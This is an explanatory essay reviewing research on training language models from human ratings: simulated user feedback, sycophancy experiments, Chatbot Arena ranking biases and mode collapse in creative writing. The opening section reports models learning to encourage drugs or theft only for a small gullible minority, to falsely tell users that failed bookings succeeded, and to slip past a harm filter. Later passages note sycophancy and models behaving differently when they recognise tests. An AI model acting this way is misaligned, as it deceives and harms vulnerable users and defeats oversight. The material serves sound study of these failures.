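Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had trained to behave safely, and put it in four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. In the second, they asked for help with a booking that then failed because of a technical error they couldn't see. In the third, they were unsure whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote thousands of openings for each kind of conversation. Language models also played the users and rated the replies.

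A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response instead of comparing two, so the researchers used a training method that needs only a set of good examples and a set of bad ones. In each round, they collected new conversations, selected those with especially positive or negative feedback, and trained the model on them. The next round used the updated model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to take drugs or steal. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of the trip. At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hearing hard truths.

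The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a "gameable" minority, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a majority who rated the chatbot more sensibly. Even when the gameable group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with the other 98%.

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty suggests why such a small share is enough, since it applies to each request separately, however rare. The researchers used a different training method, but the incentive is similar. Encouraging everyone would lose most users' approval, so the model gets the most approval by encouraging only the gameable ones. Rarity can slow learning because the model sees fewer examples, but the effect showed little sign of fading as the researchers reduced the share.

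Such behaviour is also hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, a person who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see about two of these users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. At that rate, the therapy model scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

Neither of the remedies the researchers tried was reliable. They mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. They also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead nudged users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

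The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. The background descriptions hinted that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them unusually easy to spot, although Williams and colleagues say the result held without these hints. They also concede that one setup, in which users enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was unstable. The same harms appeared in Llama and in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

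Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might encourage them to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues instead argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. This assumption seems safe for mild flattery but less certain for extreme cases, where a company would presumably have other safeguards.

### When the user prefers the worse advice

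In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues provide evidence from real people. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Four of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and anyone can download the other seven.

One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one example from the study, quoted by The Decoder, someone asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer described the person's intention to clean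 up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as regrettable.

The community's endorsement rate is 0% because of how Cheng and colleagues selected the posts. The 51% rate doesn't prove flattery on its own, because a model answering at random would get about the same result. Their other data is stronger evidence. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often by the paper's count. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position.

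The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the Reddit community had blamed in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. One version of the model was sycophantic, endorsing users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other wasn't. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on ratings from 1 to 7.

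| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
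| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't protect them from its influence, and neither did a neutral tone. Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", although these models were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

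In earlier cases, raters approved bad answers because they lacked information or were judging on someone else's behalf. Here the rater is the person asking for advice, who knows the situation and still prefers the answer that serves them worse. More reading time would probably not help much, because the rater is swayed by the pleasure of hearing that they were right. The advice also affects the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't get to rate it.

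This reading assumes that people are better off when they are more willing to make amends. That is reasonable for the imagined conflicts, where the community had blamed the person. It is less certain for the live chats, because the researchers heard only the participant's side. They looked for real conflicts similar to their examples, but some participants may still have had nothing to apologise for.

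The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as support. They therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. All the participants were in the United States, and the experiments mainly measured their intentions immediately afterwards. A letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, says the study established a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. That slightly overstates the result, since the researchers varied the replies people received, not the training that produced them.

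### What approval is still good for

A defender of user feedback can reply that most requests don't involve anyone's pride. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula will soon find out whether it works, and a thumbs-down from that person is better evidence than the opinion of an annotator who never opened the spreadsheet. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the April problem within three days, after its own tests had missed it.

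This reply holds for many requests. Even in the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, sycophantic responses scored only about 9–15% higher for quality, so a reward model could learn much from users besides a preference for flattery. But developers apply one trained model to every kind of request, so a reward that works well for formulas will also shape advice about quarrels unless something else limits its effect. A developer could use thumbs ratings only for requests where users can check the result, or treat thumbs-down clicks as reports to investigate rather than as part of a score to maximise.

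Asking users for ratings later might also help. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings suit purchases better than personal advice, because a user who never apologised to a friend may not learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. How often people return would be a poor measure of long-term satisfaction, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. According to The Decoder, HH also looked like the best version because of returning users.

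### Current models

By late 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions. It also reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, and that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to encourage delusions or dependence.

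Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague repeated tests of 50 well-known model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on the Russian site TechInsider. Almost half of the behaviours had practically disappeared from newer models, but three had become stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

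These findings can all be true, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. A model may stop encouraging delusions and still give way when a user disputes a fact. A small test in TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* had a similar result. A reporter for the technology site argued with the free version of ChatGPT about climate change. It mostly kept to the scientific consensus, but apologised for being too defensive when the reporter threatened to leave. The article also cites a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that many models could state the facts about climate change but quickly abandoned them when users objected.

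The results also depend on the questions asked. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 prompts in which someone describes their manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks for approval. The chatbots objected in about nine out of ten cases, far more often than in Cheng and colleagues' data, but some agreed with users in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, which describes the study in *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* (2026), cautions that the models were at least a year old. It adds that in Google's tests, even the newest Gemini model falls short of the company's target for a well-balanced system.

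*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested when sycophancy arises, using 13 versions of openly available models from five families at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later training includes imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so the result doesn't show that ratings alone are responsible.

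*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares models released over four years. It finds that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends on the company that built it. A single figure for "AI sycophancy" would not show either difference.

Developers now test for sycophancy, but their system cards can't show how common it is in everyday use. Anthropic lists it among the subjects of its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.5, alongside the ability to sabotage work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, a much broader judgement than a measured rate of flattery. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August 2026 models at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way. It warns in the card for GPT-6 Astra, its newest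 flagship, that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. A model that recognises a test may behave differently with a user who wants to be told they were right.

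## Public voting on anonymous chatbot answers

Chatbot Arena is a free website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The research organisation LMSYS originally ran it, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any request, reads the two answers side by side, and picks the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide can continue the conversation before voting. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It opened in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

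Like ChatGPT's users, these voters judge answers to their own requests and get no instructions. But they compare two answers, and they can't favour a brand because the chatbots are anonymous. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models, so their requests may differ from those of people using AI at work.

### From votes to a ranking

The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula but gives a score to each model instead of each answer. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

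P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

A 100-point lead gives odds of 10^0.25, or about 1.78 to 1, so the stronger model should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner. A 20-point lead gives only 53%.

The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the calculation gives less weight to each vote on a frequently shown pair. In the system Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence interval lies entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

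A single score assumes that a model is equally strong against every opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the votes violate this assumption when similar models are involved. More flexible formulas that allow circular preferences predicted new votes hardly any better. The 64% is therefore a reasonable average but may be wrong for a particular pair.

Developers value the ranking because it covers open-ended requests, which fixed tests with known answers mostly leave out. Visitors also keep bringing new questions, whereas the questions in a fixed test can end up in a model's training data. A high rank is good publicity, and the ranking can help a developer choose between finished versions of a model with different strengths.

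The votes are also useful for training, as with the general reward model in the QuALITY experiment. The site publishes some of its data and shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models there. LMArena has said that it is "a positive thing" when testing and data help models optimise for people's preferences. But a developer who trains a model on Arena votes and then reports its Arena score is using the same kind of voter to train and evaluate it.

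### What voters notice and miss

Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 of the site's comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

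These mistakes made the better model's lead look smaller. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 81% of comparisons, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%. The order stayed the same because the models differed so much in quality. If two models were nearly equal, a weakness shared among voters could decide which one ranks higher.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports one such weakness in the Arena's section for models that search the web. Voters tended to favour answers with more citations, even when the cited pages had nothing to do with the claims. In a regression on the votes, supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. An AI model judged whether the pages supported the claims, and it did so for only about 800 conversations. The analysis also can't show that citations caused the votes. But voters would have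 had to open the links to tell supporting citations from irrelevant ones, and Anthropic's hired raters often didn't do that either. On 100 of these votes, experts agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties.

Surge AI, which sells rating data and so has a commercial interest, says it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. If each vote was a choice between two answers, random votes would have agreed with Surge AI about as often. This result is hard to reconcile with the other two checks, and the difference may come from how Surge AI chose or judged its examples.

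The voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new visitors can't explain all of the increase. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. Comparisons between two answers therefore keep their meaning better than labels such as "acceptable", which may mean something different a year later.

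### Taking style out of the score

In August 2024 the site's operators wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their answer, called style control. They added terms for four features of style to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (sA − sB) + w1f1 + w2f2 + w3f3 + w4f4

Here s is a model's score, and each f measures how much the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text or lists. The length feature is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but for a lot between answers of 20 and 40. The operators then put all four features on a common scale.

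Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, and no other style term was above 0.031. If two models have the same score, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation should win about 56% of the time, the same effect as a 43-point lead in score. The style-controlled ranking uses only the s values.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Style-controlled rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
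| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily a ranking by substance. The formula estimates the weight for length from how results vary with length when the same two models meet. If the longer answer wins because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, the formula still attributes the win to length. A model that regularly includes such steps then loses points for being helpful. LMSYS acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better, and says it would take randomised trials to separate the two effects.

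In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether adjusting a ranking for how answers are presented brings it closer to other measures of ability. They used 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted rankings measured ability any better. They recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings, which at least shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

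### The Maverick that Meta entered

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had an Elo score of 1417 on LMArena. The version of Maverick that people could download was different.

The Arena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. According to The Decoder, they showed that this version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In an example from Surge AI, someone asked it for the time and got a bulleted list of options with bold text and emojis.

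The Arena also tested the version that people could download. AINews reported that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta said that it often experiments with different variants and had optimised its Arena entry for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental" and that no rule specifically banned customised models. But Meta hadn't said that the score didn't apply to the downloadable version. In a statement reprinted by Willison, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules.

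Nothing suggests that the votes for the experimental version were fake. Visitors apparently preferred its answers, so its score of 1417 was a fair measure of their preferences. But the score was misleading because Meta used it to promote a model that behaved differently.

### The best of 27 variants

Meta had also tested many other versions. In comparisons collected from the Arena between January and March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 unnamed variants from Meta and 10 from Google, as they report in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A developer could see how each variant scored, release the best one and keep the other results private. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

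This is best-of-n again, with whole models instead of answers and voters instead of a reward model. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. A variant needs about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents for that precision. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant will appear about 20 points better than it is. The same calculation for other cases gives:

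| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement, 1,200 votes each | Average overstatement, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site by secretly entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena's operators replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher score still gains 17 points from luck.

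The Arena and Singh's team disagree more about the size of the effect. The Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The simulation by Singh's team produced much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. The Arena objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. The Arena's figure is more realistic for equally good variants.

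Real variants differ, though. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 14. The best of 27 then appears about 28 points above average, and on average half of that lead is real. The Arena considers the real half desirable, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. New votes will remove only the half that came from luck. Any real lead that comes from longer answers or more emojis will remain, because the new voters like these too.

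The Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says that in March 2024 it published its rules on testing unreleased models, that any developer may enter as many variants as the site can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. In an earlier reply, the Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This reply disappointed Willison because it doesn't address the incentive to enter dozens of models and hide all but the best.

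### Practising on Arena requests

Developers whose models appear often also see more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of those models.

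Past requests are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Of the requests that Cohere's models received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

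| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence about scores on the site itself. Rankings on the two correlate very closely, but that correlation might weaken once developers train for one of them.

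The MMLU result is also weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. Practice at answering chat requests wouldn't normally teach a model more facts, so its score on a knowledge test like MMLU could stay flat even if its answers had become more useful. Testing the models on open-ended requests from another source would have been a better check. The models also learned by imitating example answers, not from votes, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on votes.

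### The rules in 2026

The Arena has since tightened its rules, which now address the kind of mismatch that occurred with Maverick. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), a developer who wants a score at launch for a model available only on the Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, the Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test it again.

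The Arena now labels scores that include votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, it had planned to use this label only for developers who tested more than ten variants at once. The Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

Arena hasn't adopted their two main proposals, to publish every variant's score and to set a firm limit on how many variants a developer may test. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's rules, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score settles. Developers also still receive conversation data from these tests to help improve their models. The later version no longer includes a provision letting a developer choose the system prompt for a public model, which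 would have let a company adjust the model's style without retraining it.

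## Stories and poems, where tastes differ

A request for a bedtime story has no right answer that a better-informed rater could look up. A story mostly succeeds if the reader enjoys it, so ratings match the goal more closely here than in the earlier cases. Training on them can still go wrong. Readers like different things, so a developer has to decide whose ratings to collect and how to combine them. Raters also judge only one or two stories at a time, so their ratings don't measure whether the next hundred stories will all be alike.

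### Learning from forum votes

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one person posts an idea, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories written for the same idea and counts the one with more upvotes as the winner.

Vote counts depend on much besides the writing. A story posted early collects votes for longer, so the researchers kept only pairs whose winner was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. Reward models trained on much larger but less carefully filtered datasets levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy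 on the test pairs.

The researchers first asked existing AI models to pick the winners without special training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the votes 73% of the time, while the smallest models agreed less than 60% of the time. Reward models fitted to the training pairs reached 78%, although they were much smaller than Claude.

Another version of the reward model learned from rationales by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write its own before giving a verdict. Accuracy fell to 72%, although the largest models that wrote rationales reached 74%. Fein and colleagues think explicit reasoning adds noise when judging stories, although it helps in mathematics and programming. But GPT-4.1's verdicts matched the votes only 70% of the time, so these particular rationales may be the problem.

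The researchers read 50 of the pairs to see what voters preferred. Winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. In one, a singer who finishes to thunderous applause turns out to be in the shower. A statistical analysis found that readers also favoured characters' inner thoughts and dark humour, and disliked long explanations of an invented world. These preferences concern the writing itself, but they also reflect the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues add that an author's reputation and the time of posting can affect votes.

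Like comparisons, upvotes don't record strength of feeling, so a story that 60 people find amusing beats one that 30 people remember for years.

The evidence is weaker that a reward model can rank stories written by AI, which it has to do in training. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 ideas, and their reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best only 56.4% of the time. That is a small advantage when comparing the best and worst of 64 stories, though the researchers take it as confirmation that the reward model works on new stories. On four of five other writing tests, which consist largely of edited AI text, the reward model scored between 47% and 54%, about the same as guessing.

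### Casual readers and trained writers

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ten famous poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. They used the first five imitations of each poet, without selecting for quality. Nature Asia's *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* (2024), a press release on the study, describes two experiments. In the first, 1,634 people tried to tell the real poems from the imitations, and they judged the imitations to be human work more often than the real poems. In the second, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality. Those who didn't know who had written the poems rated the AI ones higher. People who believed a poem came from an AI rated it lower, whoever had written it.

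Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. When explaining their guesses, participants complained that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than AI ones. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation but rejects the headline claim that the AI poems are indistinguishable from human ones. He found that nearly all the AI poems used the same few metres and rhyme schemes. A simple rule based on form correctly sorts about 88% of the study's poems into AI and human, though he devised it after seeing them. He considers Whitman's own poem far better than the imitation and says this is close to an objective truth. Yet he calls a preference for the cheerful, shallow poem perfectly reasonable. He suspects that more accessible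 poets, such as Kipling or Frost, would have done better against ChatGPT.

Both judgements can be right, because a poem can aim to please on a quick first reading or to reward rereading. The experiment measured only first impressions, as would a developer who paid raters to read quickly.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of casual and trained readers. Professionally trained writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. 28 experts from leading US writing programmes and 131 people recruited online compared AI passages with human ones, without knowing which was which. They judged which passage was closer to the author's style or which was better written.

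The AI models first worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then trained ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table gives odds ratios. Those above 1 favour the AI, and those below 1 favour the human writers.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
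| Lay readers, style | 0.86 (no clear preference) | 8.29 |
| Lay readers, quality | 1.55 | 2.42 |

The ratios above 8 make the results in the last column look more one-sided than they were. The researchers estimated that the specially trained AI won about 74% of comparisons on style and 58% to 61% on quality.

The first column matters more to a developer collecting ratings. When asked which passage was better written, experts strongly preferred the human passages and lay readers preferred the AI ones. A reward model fitted to the experts' choices would push an AI away from its usual style, while one fitted to the lay readers' choices would reinforce it. Neither group made a factual mistake, so the developer can't use an answer key to choose between their ratings and has to decide which readers the stories are for.

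The lay readers also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their judgments of quality scored 0.15, compared with 0.41 for the experts'. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this, because lay tastes are diverse. But inattention would produce the same low figure. Showing the same readers the same passages a month later would help distinguish diverse tastes from inattention, because a person with a real preference should usually repeat it.

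Experts aren't always the better choice. Writers trained in similar programmes may share tastes that most readers don't have, and a company selling light fiction would do badly by following them. The experts also didn't always prefer human work, and favoured the AI's writing once it had been trained on an author's books. This second round of training, which used imitation instead of ratings, also removed many of the clichés that had put the experts off. This suggests that training on good examples can sometimes remove faults that ratings from badly chosen raters would leave in.

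### Why the stories become alike

Even if every reader likes the story they get, the stories together may lack variety. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that help from AI could raise the ratings of individual stories while making them more similar, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF makes a model's outputs less diverse. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) still cites their work as evidence of the problem, which researchers call mode collapse. Optimisation causes part of it by turning a small majority preference into a near-certain choice. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace another part to the raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have encountered before and more readily believe what is easy to read.

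To test this, the researchers used a set of human ratings called HelpSteer, in which raters give each answer separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability a language model gave it before any training on ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

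This result shows that raters can favour conventional text even when it is no more accurate. They aren't necessarily wrong to do so, because the test holds only correctness constant and typical answers may also be clearer. The effect may be stronger or weaker for fiction, since HelpSteer consists of answers to general requests.

*Verbalized Sampling* adds this preference to the reward, with α for its strength:

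reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives, for answers of equal true quality,

trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Suppose a model outputs one of two equally good jokes, and 60% of the time it is the familiar one. With α = 0.57, the lower of the paper's two estimates, and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the familiar joke's share rises to 94%.

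However, this calculation exaggerates the effect, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 20 tokens, the same preference would raise the share only from 60% to about 63%. The effect is greater when answers differ more in how typical they are. The estimate supports the direction of the argument but doesn't show how much of the lost variety comes from raters.

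As with other biases that raters share, neither a more accurate reward model nor more ratings of the same kind would help.

### Asking for several stories at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no new training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one. In the paper's example, five separate requests for a joke all produced the same pun about coffee getting mugged, while a single request for five produced five different jokes. The model still gives its most typical reply, but that reply is now a varied list instead of the most typical joke.

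The researchers measured variety on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning:

| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this automatic measure, most of the gain comes from asking for five answers. For jokes, adding probabilities accounts for only 3.7 of the 32.5 points gained. When people rated how different the answers were on a scale of 1 to 4, jokes showed the same pattern, rising from 1.83 to 2.93 with five answers and to 3.01 with probabilities added. For stories, though, asking for five answers hardly changed the ratings (2.74 to 2.76), while adding probabilities raised them to 3.06.

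*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, reports that the method does about as well as a plain request for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. Its tests use questions with many possible answers, so they don't rule out a benefit for stories.

Quality is harder to assess. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality, the same model that agreed with Reddit's readers on 73% of story pairs. The scores fell slightly when models wrote five answers at once, mainly for smaller models. Someone also has to choose among the five stories, which suits a novelist looking for ideas better than a parent who wants one story at bedtime.

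Developers can also change the training to encourage variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* lists several methods, including keeping rare but good answers among the preferred examples and adding a reward for novelty and surprise. With these methods, the developer has to decide how much quality to give up for variety.

### What averaging leaves out

Suppose a developer must choose between two styles for a story app and asks 100 readers. Style A is brisk and joky, and 55 readers like it slightly better, gaining 1 unit of enjoyment compared with style B. The other 45 can't stand it and lose 10 units each. In a comparison, A wins by 55 votes to 45. But switching everyone from B to A changes total enjoyment by

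55 × 1 − 45 × 10 = −395 units

The reward model, fitted only to the votes, scores A higher than B. With β = 0.1, training raises A's share of the stories from 50% to 88%. This increases the 100 readers' expected loss, relative to always using B, from about 198 units to about 348.

The example assumes that enjoyment can be added up across people. Asking readers for scores wouldn't settle whether it can, because some score more generously than others, and readers can exaggerate to get their way.

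*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats differences in taste as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In the paper's example, an AI adviser on university admissions learns from its users, most of whom come from wealthy families. These users would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training makes the adviser mention these grants less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the poorer students.

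They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. With two answers, this is the same as majority rule. With three, it can differ. Suppose 60 readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A:

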